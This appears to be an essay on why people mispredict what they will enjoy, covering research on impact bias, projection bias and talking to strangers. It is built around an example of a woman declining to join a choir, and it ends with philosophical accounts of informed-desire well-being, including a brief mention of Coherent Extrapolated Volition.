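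Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 studies with almost 10,000 participants and found that, overall, people overestimated their emotions by 0.55 standard deviations. For general feelings, the error was 0.80 when researchers measured them after a delay and 0.16 immediately after the event. For feelings about the event itself, the error was 0.37 after a delay and practically zero immediately afterwards. Of these four estimates, only the 0.80 differed reliably from zero. However, few studies measured feelings about the event after a delay, and their results are compatible with anything from no error to a large one.

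Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, argued that this analysis left out many studies that contradict its conclusion, classified studies badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and Kaplan (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that the pattern stayed the same when they made the exclusions and changes their critics wanted.

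At least one entry in the original analysis does look incomplete. It lists an effect of −0.10 for the study of students and their relationships, which matches the accurate forecasts about new love and seems to omit the break-ups. Adding the break-ups would not support the critics' case, because that study measured general happiness after a delay, and a larger error there would widen the contrast that Levine and colleagues describe.

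Later work supports a narrower version of the impact bias, in which people exaggerate how much an event will affect their general happiness but do not exaggerate all their future feelings. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their emotion about the event fairly well. They were worse at predicting how often they would feel it and how much the event would affect their mood, and they overestimated the effect on mood more as time passed.

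Maya's forecast is mostly of the kind that proved accurate on average. "I would hate it" is about how she would feel while singing, so the studies of tenure and football give her colleague little reason to doubt it. He could cite them if she had said that joining would ruin her autumn. But a single forecast can still be wrong when the average error is near zero. Among the pooled studies of feelings about an event immediately after it, the effects ranged from an underestimate of 0.58 standard deviations to an overestimate of 0.45.

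### Ordinary days

Mathieu and Gosling reanalysed past studies in 2012 and found that people's forecasts of their feelings tended to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. Even the relative accuracy was modest, since the average correlation between forecast and actual feelings, which Levine and colleagues report from 16 studies, was 0.28. In a typical study of this kind, each person forecasts their reaction to a single event. The correlation therefore shows that people who expected to be more upset than others were somewhat more upset, but not whether a person can predict which of two evenings they would enjoy more.

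To find that out, researchers need many forecasts from each person. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) collected them from 209 adults in Australia over a week. Nine times a day, at unpredictable moments, a phone app asked participants how peaceful, relaxed, excited, enthusiastic, sad, dull, anxious and irritated they felt right then, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Every evening they predicted the same feelings for the next day and then rated the day just ended. They also forecast the whole week before it began and looked back on it when it was over.

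The table gives the average forecast error in points. A positive number means people predicted more of the feeling than they reported.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings at the time | Compared with ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, next day | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Negative feelings, next day | 5.7 | −0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Positive feelings, next week | 3.3 | −2.2 (no reliable difference) |
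| Negative feelings, next week | 16.0 | 8.1 |

The errors are small for next-day predictions. The clear exception is negative feelings over the week, which participants considerably overestimated. They predicted a level of about 40 but reported about 24 when the app prompted them.

The accuracy of participants' predictions depended on when they rated their feelings. Their predictions of the next day's negative feelings matched the ratings they gave at the end of that day, but were almost 6 points higher than the ratings they gave during it. They remembered their days as more unpleasant than they had felt on average at the time. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and later ratings agree because people rely on memory for both, whereas they base a rating at the time on the experience itself. Similarly, earlier research on holidays found that people predicted and remembered stronger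 emotions than they reported while they were away.

The ratings during the day are therefore the better measure of experienced enjoyment, although participants missed almost three in ten of the app's prompts and may have felt different at those times. The evening ratings still matter because they record how people remember the day. If someone expects a bad day and later remembers one, her memory will seem to confirm the forecast even if most of the day was fine.

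Participants also had some ability to tell better days from worse ones. The within-person slope for positive feelings was 0.26, meaning that when someone's forecast for a day was 10 points above their own average forecast, their ratings during that day were about 2.6 points higher on average. The slope for negative feelings was 0.25, and the slopes for the evening ratings were slightly steeper, at 0.31 and 0.27. The findings held when Moeck and colleagues controlled for how participants had rated the previous day. This control matters because a mood that affected the forecast and lasted into the next day could produce the same result.

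The slope of 0.26 describes how far to discount a forecast. If an observer knows only that a participant expects tomorrow to be 20 points better than usual, he should expect it to be about 5 points better. The slope doesn't measure the proportion of forecasts that were correct, or how often people ranked two days correctly. In the original version of Maya's three invitations, for example, she ranks them perfectly, but the slope is 0.45 because her forecasts span 40 points and her enjoyment only 18.

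How often people ranked days correctly also depends on how widely their feelings varied around their forecasts. The spreads that Moeck and colleagues report imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between a person's forecast of her positive feelings and her evening rating of the day. If both followed bell curves, her forecasts would put two randomly chosen days in the right order about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

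An average error of 2 points can come from forecasts that are all slightly too high, or from large misses in both directions that mostly cancel out. The same spreads show that it was mainly the second here, since a miss of 10 or 15 points either way was not unusual on a typical day. Moeck and colleagues describe people as "reasonably accurate", which is fair for their averages but too favourable to a single person's forecast for a single day.

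However, ordinary days are hard to predict. For most people, one weekday feels much like the next, and the events that make one better may be impossible to foresee the night before. Mood ratings are also imprecise, which flattens the slope even if the forecasts are good. A choice between a choir rehearsal and an evening alone may involve a much larger difference, and the person knows in advance what each option is. The slopes across people are much steeper, around 0.8 for ratings during the day, but they don't help with such a choice because they mean only that people who generally expect to feel good generally do.

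Moeck and colleagues also analysed a study of specific events, in which 69 Stanford students and alumni kept a diary for two weeks. Each morning they named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15, each about 4 per cent of the scale. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large, while predictions of sadness and disgust had no reliable error. The within-person slopes were 0.48 for negative feelings and 0.61 for positive ones, much steeper than for whole days. One would expect this if people predict better when they have a particular event in mind.

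These results may overstate how accurate the forecasts were. Participants rated these events only in the evening, and in the Australian study evening ratings made forecasts look better than ratings at the time did. Just before rating their feelings, they also had to say whether the event had gone as expected, which may have reminded them of their forecasts. Most of the events were also only mildly unpleasant, with an average forecast for negative feelings of 1.86, close to the bottom of the scale. The results may therefore not apply to Maya, who expects to hate the choir.

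### When people underestimate

People sometimes underestimate how strongly they will react to an event, rather than overestimate it. Coleman describes a study in which people overestimated how bad they would feel after a break-up but underestimated how bad they would feel about it on Valentine's Day. Other people have underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger. Exceptions like these led Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge to propose in 2017 that people are most likely to overestimate their reaction when an event seems important, likely and near, and more likely to underestimate it when the event seems minor, improbable or remote.

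The explanation is that these features matter more to someone predicting an event than to someone living through it. A person who imagines winning a raffle knows little about the experience except the size of the prize, the odds and the date of the draw. Once she has won, she is absorbed in the event itself. She might forecast 20 points of pleasure for winning a box of chocolates and 90 for a car, but then feel 35 if she wins the chocolates or 75 if she wins the car. Her forecasts were too far apart, so she underestimated the small prize and overestimated the large one. She still ranked the prizes correctly, so if the theory is right, such errors can be common without causing many bad choices.

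The Stanford diaries agree with the theory, since the events were close and probable and people slightly exaggerated how unpleasant they would be. But they test only half of it, because the participants made no forecasts about remote or unlikely events, for which the theory predicts underestimates. The way participants picked the events could also have produced the result without any psychological bias. If someone's forecasts are too high for some events and too low for others, the event she dreads most will tend to be one she has overestimated, because overestimating it helped put it at the top of her list.

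Both explanations suggest that Maya probably exaggerates how awful the choir would be, because it is close, she would certainly have to sing if she accepted, and she expects to hate it. Her colleague may therefore move her forecast some way towards the middle of the scale. But she may still be right to refuse. If she puts the choir at 10 and an ordinary Thursday at home at 65, even an error of 16 points, the largest average error that Moeck and colleagues found, would raise the choir only to 26. Her colleague would need evidence of a far larger error to conclude that she would be happier singing. Diary studies are poorly suited to providing that evidence, because they record how people felt about events they experienced, and people who avoid an event they expect to hate cannot rate it.

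## Why do people mispredict what they will enjoy?

To judge whether Maya's forecast about the choir could be badly wrong, her colleague would have to know how she made it. She pictured a rehearsal and estimated how she would feel there. The picture may be inaccurate, and even if it is accurate, the estimate may be wrong. She may also be afraid to try something new, and that fear can stop her from finding out whether she was right.

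### False assumptions

People can mispredict what they will enjoy because an event turns out differently from the one they imagined. *Affective Forecasting: Knowing What to Want* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) gives the example of people who picture a faithful dog that fetches the newspaper, then get one that chews shoes and needs a walk at six in the morning in freezing rain. They may have been right about how much they would enjoy the dog they pictured, but they were wrong about what their dog would be like.

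Suppose Maya says she would hate her colleague's choir because she is picturing an audition and a solo in front of forty strangers. The choir has neither. She may be right about how she would feel about auditions and solos, but even if she generally predicts her feelings well, her forecast about this choir isn't reliable. Her colleague is in a good position to notice the error because he knows what happens at rehearsals, and he can correct it without claiming to know anything about her feelings. But he has to ask what she is picturing, because she hasn't mentioned the solo. She may still expect to hate the choir after picturing a real rehearsal.

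Someone who has little experience of a situation can also fall back on a general theory of how people react to it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their past reactions this way, and people seem to predict future ones this way too. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010), 53 students picked their favourite, middling and least favourite jellybean flavours from a list of eight. They then marked a line to predict how much they would enjoy the middling flavour after eating the favourite, and after eating the least favourite. The two predictions differed by 34.5 points on average. When the students ate the jellybeans about a month later, their two ratings differed by only 8.9 points. Some of the 8.9-point difference was probably chance, because the researchers counted differences in either direction.

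Sixty per cent of the students expected the middling flavour to taste better after a bad one, and 38 per cent expected it to taste better after a good one. Both groups greatly overestimated how much the order would matter.

People have similar theories about themselves, for example that company drains them. Duffy, Helzer and colleagues (2018), in *Pessimistic expectations and poorer experiences*, tested this theory with 146 people aged 18 to 30, who spent 20 minutes getting to know one another in small groups. Before and after, participants named the colour of the letters in words such as "BLUE" written in red, which people tend to do more slowly when they are mentally tired. The less extraverted participants believed more strongly that mental effort uses up a person's energy, but the conversations did not slow them down any more than they slowed the others.

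Participants also rated how happy and how energetic they felt, for a combined score from 2 to 14. They averaged 8.97 when they arrived and expected to fall to 8.55, but rose to 10.20. However, 20 minutes is much shorter than most parties, and a test of reaction times may miss the tiredness people feel after a draining evening. No comparison group spent the 20 minutes alone, so part of the improvement in mood may have had other causes.

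If Maya explains her refusal by saying "I'm just not a group person", she is applying a theory of this kind. It may fit the team sports and office parties she based it on but not a choir, where for most of the evening nobody has to make conversation. Her colleague can ask what the theory is based on, but he can't refute it by citing an average from a laboratory study.

### Biases

Even someone who pictures the right event can misjudge her reaction to it by paying too much attention to one of its features. In *Does living in California make people happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate satisfaction with life overall and with aspects of it such as the climate. Some students answered for themselves, and others predicted how someone like them in one of the two regions would answer. Midwesterners and Californians were equally satisfied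 with their own lives, but those who rated someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied. They also thought the climate mattered more to people in the other region than to people in their own.

The Californians did like their weather much better, but it made little difference to their overall satisfaction, according to Econlib's (2010) summary of the study. Schkade and Kahneman call the error a focusing illusion. People comparing the two regions think about how they differ, and the weather is the obvious difference. Someone who lives in California spends more time thinking about exams and friends than about the weather. The football fans studied by Wilson and colleagues made a similar mistake when they predicted how happy they would be after a game and forgot about the rest of the week.

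Schkade and Kahneman's students judged other people's lives, and none had to predict how they themselves would feel after moving. There is also some evidence against focusing as an explanation for errors about illness. If healthy people overestimate patients' misery because they think only about the disease, they should become more optimistic when they consider the rest of a patient's life. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) reports that several attempts to broaden people's attention in this way made them more pessimistic instead.

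Maya may be thinking mainly about other people hearing her voice. During a real rehearsal, she would spend long stretches listening while the conductor worked with the tenors, and when she sang, the other altos would mostly cover her voice. But her colleague should not assume that she has exaggerated how much being heard would matter, because one dreadful feature can spoil an evening for some people. Focusing on that feature is an error only if she gives it more weight in her forecast than it would have at the rehearsal.

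People also underestimate how quickly they recover from bad experiences. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people recover from a bad experience partly by explaining it, often in a way that flatters them or makes the loss seem smaller. They mostly don't notice themselves doing this, so they leave it out of their forecasts. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' experiments, participants were turned down for a desirable job. Ten minutes later, those rejected by a single interviewer were less upset than those rejected by a whole team, a difference participants had not foreseen. It is easier to dismiss one interviewer's opinion than the opinion of a whole team.

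Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, Meyvis and colleagues asked 19 Philadelphia Eagles supporters to predict how happy they would be in general five days after a defeat. Their predictions averaged 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 7, but their actual ratings after the Eagles lost averaged 4.89. The supporters may have focused too much on the game or underestimated how well they would recover, and either would explain the error equally well.

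A second study, by Meyvis and colleagues, is better evidence because participants predicted and rated their feelings about the result of the 2008 presidential election itself. Seventy-three supporters of John McCain were less unhappy in the week after his defeat than they had expected, predicting an average of 1.89 on a nine-point scale and reporting 2.73. This conflicts with Levine and colleagues' finding that McCain's supporters were as unhappy about the result as they had expected. The difference may be partly because Levine and colleagues studied students, while Meyvis and colleagues used a national panel with a median age of 36. It is therefore uncertain how often people underestimate their recovery when they are thinking only of the event.

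Explaining an event can dull pleasure as well as pain. In another experiment that Wilson and Gilbert describe, researchers gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, the students were in a better mood if the text on the card made the gift hard to explain. Other students, who only predicted their mood, expected to be in a better mood if the gift was easy to explain.

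Maya might imagine her voice cracking on a high note and expect to still be embarrassed a week later. If it happened, she would probably have decided by the time she got home that the piece was too high for altos, and she might be joking about it by the weekend. When she predicts how she will feel, she overlooks how readily she will make excuses for herself. Wilson and Gilbert add that people try harder to see the good in a choice they cannot undo, and do not expect this either. Maya might therefore come to like the choir less if she could leave at any time than if she had committed for the year.

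A further bias concerns changes in a person's own condition. Tastes vary with hunger, tiredness, mood and habit. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They call this projection bias, and give a formula for it:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

Utility here means how much enjoyment a person gets from something, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the bias. Suppose a hungry diner orders dessert with her starter. She would get 10 units of enjoyment from the dessert if she ate it now, but she will get only 4 by the end of the meal. If *a* is 0.5, she predicts 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Her prediction is below 10 because she understands that she will want the dessert less later, but it is still too high. If *a* were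 0, she would correctly predict 4, and if it were 1, she would predict 10, as though she were going to stay hungry.

A diner who orders dessert while hungry may overestimate how much she will enjoy it at the end of the meal. This error matters if it makes her choose the dessert over something she would have enjoyed more, such as a coffee. If her taste for coffee does not depend on hunger, she will predict her enjoyment of the coffee correctly but may still order the dessert because she overestimates it.

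The best illustration is a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who offered office workers a choice of snacks for delivery a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones included crisps and chocolate bars. Some workers chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The delivery also came at one of these two times. The table gives the percentage in each group who chose an unhealthy snack.

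| When choosing | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Workers who expected to be hungry when the snack arrived chose more unhealthy snacks, as one would expect if hunger makes a chocolate bar more appealing. But their hunger at the time of choosing also affected their choices, although it would be gone by then. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the groups whose present and future hunger matched as showing what people really wanted in each condition. By that standard, 26 per cent should have chosen an unhealthy snack for delivery after lunch, and 78 per cent for delivery when they would be hungry. Workers whose hunger would change adjusted too little: 42 per cent of those who were hungry chose an unhealthy snack for after lunch, and 56 per cent of those who had just eaten chose one for when they would be hungry.

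Treating these percentages as utilities gives an *a* of about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for those who had just eaten. This is only a rough illustration, because a percentage of workers doesn't measure anyone's enjoyment. It also assumes that the matching groups, who were choosing a week ahead too, predicted their tastes correctly. The experiment does show that people make this error even about hunger, which everyone has felt thousands of times. Loewenstein and colleagues found evidence of the same pattern for other states, including thirst, pain and fear. They know of one possible exception, noise, where people mispredict even the direction of the change. People expect to get used to noise, but they often become more irritated by it.

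Maya was tired after work when her colleague invited her, and the invitation made her uneasy. Suppose that singing with strangers at that moment would have given her 2 out of 10, but that on a Thursday in November, when she was rested and knew some of the other singers, she would get 7. If *a* is 0.5, she predicts 4.5. An evening at home gives her 6, so she refuses something she would have enjoyed more. If her colleague had asked her in the interval of a thrilling concert, the same bias could have led her to accept by mistake. Her colleague cannot use the formula to calculate her true enjoyment, because he doesn't know *a*, and Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that it is the same for every kind of state. But he could ask her again on a different day, and if her answer changed with her mood, he would have some reason to suspect projection bias.

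### Fear of the unfamiliar

In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some commuters on Chicago trains and buses to start a conversation with another passenger, some to sit alone, and others to do what they normally did. Those who talked reported the most pleasant journeys, but commuters who only imagined these journeys predicted that talking would be less pleasant than sitting alone. They thought only about 40 per cent of strangers would be willing to talk. Every passenger whom a participant approached was willing, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*, though participants chose whom to approach and probably avoided anyone who was asleep or looked unfriendly.

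*Hello, stranger?* (Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, 2022) later repeated the experiment on trains in and out of London. It reports results for 383 commuters, who predicted how their journey would compare with a normal one and rated it afterwards, on a scale from −3 to 3. Commuters told to talk averaged 0.89, compared with 0.35 for those who sat alone and 0.41 for those who did what they normally did. Talking was again the most pleasant, but these commuters had expected it to be, unlike those in Chicago, who thought solitude would be better. They slightly underestimated how pleasant talking would be, with forecasts averaging 0.73 for talking, 0.40 for sitting alone and 0.19 for a normal journey.

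About 11 per cent of the commuters in the conversation group withdrew when they heard what they had to do, compared with about 1 per cent in the solitude group. Those who most dreaded a conversation may therefore be missing from both the average forecasts and the average ratings. On the other hand, the conversation group's results include the 22 per cent who stayed in the experiment but talked to no one, and who had less pleasant journeys than those who talked.

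Londoners expected to enjoy conversations with strangers, yet only 14 per cent of these commuters regularly had conversations on the train. The researchers found a possible explanation through a mistake. They had used an early version of their instructions, so Londoners had imagined having a conversation, whereas people in Chicago had imagined *trying* to have one. In a second study, 148 London commuters imagined one or the other. Those who imagined having a conversation predicted an average of 1.00, compared with 0.48 for those who imagined trying. The wording made no difference to predictions about sitting alone.

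Trying to start a conversation therefore seems to put people off more than having one. Commuters thought that only a quarter of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk, and that starting a conversation would be harder than ending one. But forecasts for trying to talk were still slightly more positive than forecasts for sitting alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for what worried commuters is also mixed. Those who thought others would be more interested in talking expected a better journey, but the percentage of passengers they believed would be willing was almost unrelated to how pleasant they expected the attempt to be.

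People's fears about conversations seem to be more exaggerated than their forecasts of overall enjoyment. Sandstrom and Boothby (2020), in *Why do people avoid talking to strangers?*, analysed seven studies with 2,304 participants in total. Before talking to a stranger, people worried that they would not enjoy it, would dislike the other person or would not know what to say, and that the other person would have the same three problems. Afterwards, they reported that all six worries had been excessive, by between 0.79 and 1.57 standard deviations. The London commuters underestimated their enjoyment of the journey on which they talked to someone by only about 0.17 standard deviations. That figure measures mood over the whole journey, so a person could be badly wrong about awkward silences and still be nearly right about how pleasant the trip would be.

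Sandstrom and Boothby describe their analysis as exploratory, and it depends entirely on people's own reports. In some of the studies participants talked to a fellow student, and in others they chose someone to approach, so the results may not apply to more difficult strangers. In contrast, participants in a 2019 study reported being less happy in the presence of strangers than at the previous measurement. But that study could not distinguish talking to strangers from only sitting near them in a waiting room, so experiments that randomly assign people to talk are more informative.

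When Maya says she would hate the choir, she may be thinking less about singing than about walking into a hall full of people who already know each other. Her colleague could find out by asking her to imagine that she has been a member for two months. If that appeals to her, she is put off by being new. His invitation has already removed one of the uncertainties that troubled the commuters, because she knows at least one person there wants her to come.

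### Why experience does not always teach

People often don't notice that their forecasts were wrong, and so don't correct the next ones, because they misremember what they predicted. Five days after the Super Bowl, Meyvis and colleagues asked Eagles supporters to recall their forecasts of how they would feel. The supporters had predicted a rating of 3.95 and now gave 4.89, but they remembered predicting 4.47. The error they remembered was less than half the actual error. After the election, McCain's supporters also remembered their forecasts as closer to how they now felt, whether they recalled them before or after rating their feelings.

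The likely reason is that people use their present feelings to reconstruct what they must have expected. Meyvis and colleagues tested this by changing people's moods. In June 2008, after Barack Obama won the Democratic nomination, they asked 52 students how happy they had expected in February to be if he won. Students listening to a cheerful piece by Mozart recalled an average of 6.75 out of 9, and those listening to a sombre piece by Mahler recalled 5.54. The students had not recorded a forecast in February, so the experiment shows that mood affects what people think they expected, but not how accurate their memories were.

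The jellybean experiment tested more directly whether forgetting prevents learning. After eating the jellybeans, some students happened to see their original predictions at the top of their papers, while others did not. All then made similar predictions about ice cream. Among those who had seen their old forecasts, the predicted order effect was 31.8 points smaller for ice cream than for jellybeans. Among the others, it was only 11.9 points smaller. When this second group later tried to recall their jellybean forecasts, they remembered predicting a difference of 12.4 points when they had actually predicted 29.8, so they saw almost no error to learn from.

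The reminder probably helped less than these figures suggest. The published averages imply that the students who got it started with more extreme forecasts, about 41 points against 30, so their forecasts had more room to shrink. But they also ended lower, at about 9 points against 18. The different starting point wouldn't explain that by itself, unless unusually extreme forecasts tend to shrink without a reminder. The experiment is good evidence that reminders can help, but it had only 53 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

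If Maya dreaded a cousin's wedding three years ago, enjoyed it, and now remembers expecting it to be quite nice, she has lost her best evidence that her dread can mislead her. People can also lose this evidence by misremembering the experience instead of the forecast, as Moeck and colleagues' participants did when they recalled their days.

Someone who refuses an experience never learns whether they would have enjoyed it. The organisational theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. They argue that people repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so they learn more about the options they like than about those they dislike. If an option goes badly the first time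 by chance, people don't try it again and so don't correct their first impression.

The effect can occur even when people are rational. Suppose a newcomer to a choir would get 80 points of enjoyment from a random half of rehearsals and 30 from the rest, an average of 55. An evening at home reliably gives her 50, so she would do better to join. But if 100 such newcomers each go once and return only if they enjoyed it more than an evening at home, about 50 will stop after one rehearsal, convinced that rehearsals give them 30 points. That conclusion is reasonable given what they saw, and because they don't return, they will never see anything that contradicts it. Those whose first rehearsal gave them 80 will go back and discover that some rehearsals are worse.

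Maya's forecast works in the same way, even though she did not have a bad first rehearsal. Because she expects to hate the choir, she stays away and doesn't find out whether she is right, whereas a few Thursdays would have corrected a mistaken belief that she would love it. This suggests that people's unjustified dislikes last longer than their unjustified enthusiasms. Epley and Schroeder found a similar pattern among taxi passengers in Chicago. Passengers who usually talked to their drivers correctly expected to enjoy it, while those who rarely talked wrongly expected that conversation would make the ride less pleasant than keeping to themselves.

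Passengers who enjoy talking may talk more for that reason. Sandstrom and Boothby give better evidence that experience corrects fear. They found that people worried less about a future conversation after having one, though still more than that conversation justified. In the only one of their studies that tested several conversations over a week, the excess worry disappeared.

In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt examined whether people also avoid larger changes that would make them happier. Visitors to a website tossed a virtual coin, more than 20,000 times in total, to help them make decisions they were struggling with, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship. Nobody had to obey the result, but people whose coin favoured a change were more likely to make one. Six months later, this group also reported being happier than people whose coin had favoured no change.

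Because the coin toss was random, the people who got heads and the people who got tails should have been alike at the start. If undecided people forecast well, those who made a change and those who did not should have ended up about equally happy on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about making important changes.

But the participants had sought out a website and were willing to consult a coin toss about decisions as serious as their marriage, so they may have been more ready for a change than others with the same doubts. They also rated their own happiness, and someone who has just left a job has good reason to persuade herself that she was right. People whose change went badly may have been less willing to answer a survey about it. Levitt encouraged participants to name a friend or relative who could confirm their answers, which helps, but a friend learns how a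 new job is going mainly from the person who took it. Most importantly, the participants were undecided and Maya was not, so the study gives her colleague little reason to think she would be happier if she joined the choir because of a coin toss.

### When fear is good evidence

A fear can be reasonable even if the feared event usually does not happen. A swimmer may sensibly stay out of a river with a strong current even if she would cross it safely nine times out of ten. A forecast of how much she would enjoy the swim does not capture this, because she is avoiding a small chance of drowning rather than an unpleasant swim. An observer should therefore ask how bad the worst outcome would be as well as how likely it is. At a choir rehearsal, the worst outcome is usually embarrassment. But if Maya has a damaged vocal cord, or has heard that the conductor humiliates newcomers, she is responding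 to a real risk, and the pleasant conversations of London commuters are not evidence against her fear.

Fear can also reflect temperament. On average, Duffy and colleagues' participants felt better after mingling with strangers, but the more extraverted they were, the more they gained. The researchers estimate that the least extraverted 17 per cent felt no better or worse afterwards. A further 38 per cent, who were also at or below the average for extraversion, expected to feel worse but felt better. These percentages come from fitting a line through everyone's scores, so some people will have felt much better or worse than their extraversion would predict.

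The British Psychological Society reports that introverts and extraverts alike enjoyed talking to strangers in the Chicago experiments. The London results still suggest a reason to take quiet people's forecasts seriously. Among commuters who talked, the more extraverted ones both expected and had a better journey. Extraversion had almost no correlation with the size of the prediction error, so the quieter commuters were no worse at predicting how much they would enjoy a conversation.

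A general tendency to worry is a poorer guide to how someone will feel than their forecast for the specific event. Duffy and colleagues also measured how much participants feared other people's disapproval, and found no correlation with how their mood changed during the party. Among the less extraverted, those who feared disapproval more made a slightly better impression on the people they talked to. Participants' forecasts were too pessimistic on average, but those who forecast a better mood than others did also tended to feel better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. This is partly because people who arrived in a good mood expected to stay in one and did.

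Maya's fear is therefore better evidence if she can name what she is afraid of, if the choir really involves it, and if she has done something similar often enough to know how it feels after the first few minutes. If she has sung at four office karaoke nights and felt sick each time until she got home, she knows something about herself that her colleague does not. If she has always left before her turn, she has felt the dread but doesn't yet know how she feels when she sings.

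## What would a person's corrected preference be?

Suppose Maya refused to join the choir only because she pictured singing a solo, and the choir has no solos. Her corrected preference is what she would prefer without that mistake, and her colleague can find it out by telling her there are no solos and asking again. Many philosophers take this idea much further and hold that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

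### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would soon help, though he finds them distasteful. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete knowledge of his own body, history and surroundings, has a perfect imagination, and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so they are good for him.

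Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he had to step back into Lonnie's place. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because becoming fully informed changes a person's needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, but he may well want Lonnie to look for some. Similarly, a fully informed Maya would already know how it feels to sing with the altos, so she might see no point in a trial rehearsal for herself but still want the actual Maya to go to one.

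On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. Those facts also explain Lonnie-Plus's preference. Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is just as dehydrated but happens to want clear fluids. Tad drinks them and perks up, even if he has never heard of dehydration, while Lonnie stays listless. The account also allows that Lonnie might learn everything about milk and still want it, but he would then have a reason not to act on the craving.

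The philosopher David Enoch questions giving such authority to the wishes of a hypothetical person. If a person's desires determine what is good for her, he asks, why improve them first? Checking a watch's battery makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be right. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that a desire based on a false picture is in a sense not a desire for the thing itself. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines. Sobel compares informing her to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which people clean their palates between flavours and vary the order, and which the organisers can run without any opinion about which flavour ought to win.

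I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, and it also limits what information is for.

 It gives Maya's colleague a reason to correct her picture of a rehearsal, but no reason to tell her who founded the choir.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes the same kind of standard for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, but only where those extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gives him box B is acting on what he would ask for if he knew that one fact. The full proposal goes much further, since it also allows for changes in what people care about. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, points out that the proposal closely resembles the philosophers' theories, so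 an objection to them may count against it too.

### Can one mind compare all the lives open to her?

To rank every life Maya could lead, her informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) considers two ways a person might learn this. Maya could go through the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the early ones would change how she experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers a hundred first kisses cannot learn what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover the memories at the end. She would then have many verdicts, each from a different point of view, and they might conflict.

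Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that a fully informed adviser would have a point of view. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that choosing between peach and licorice ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness changes them, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer either.

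Rosati also argues that the actual person might not care what this adviser wants. For example, a man might hurt his friends by freely listing their faults. His adviser needs empathy to understand how they feel. If the man himself has none, he may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares that an imaginary version of himself loves it.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. More usefully, he points out that the arguments apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about one's options. A theory could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Gwern similarly rejects the requirement that the adviser never make mistakes, because no moral theory could meet it. A commenter on Gwern's post adds that if some informed versions of a person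 would recommend one life and others another, we can say that neither life is better for her.

Railton's own defence starts from the fact that people do seem to know how someone's desires would change if a few of their beliefs changed. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such changes might lead to Lonnie-Plus. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'".

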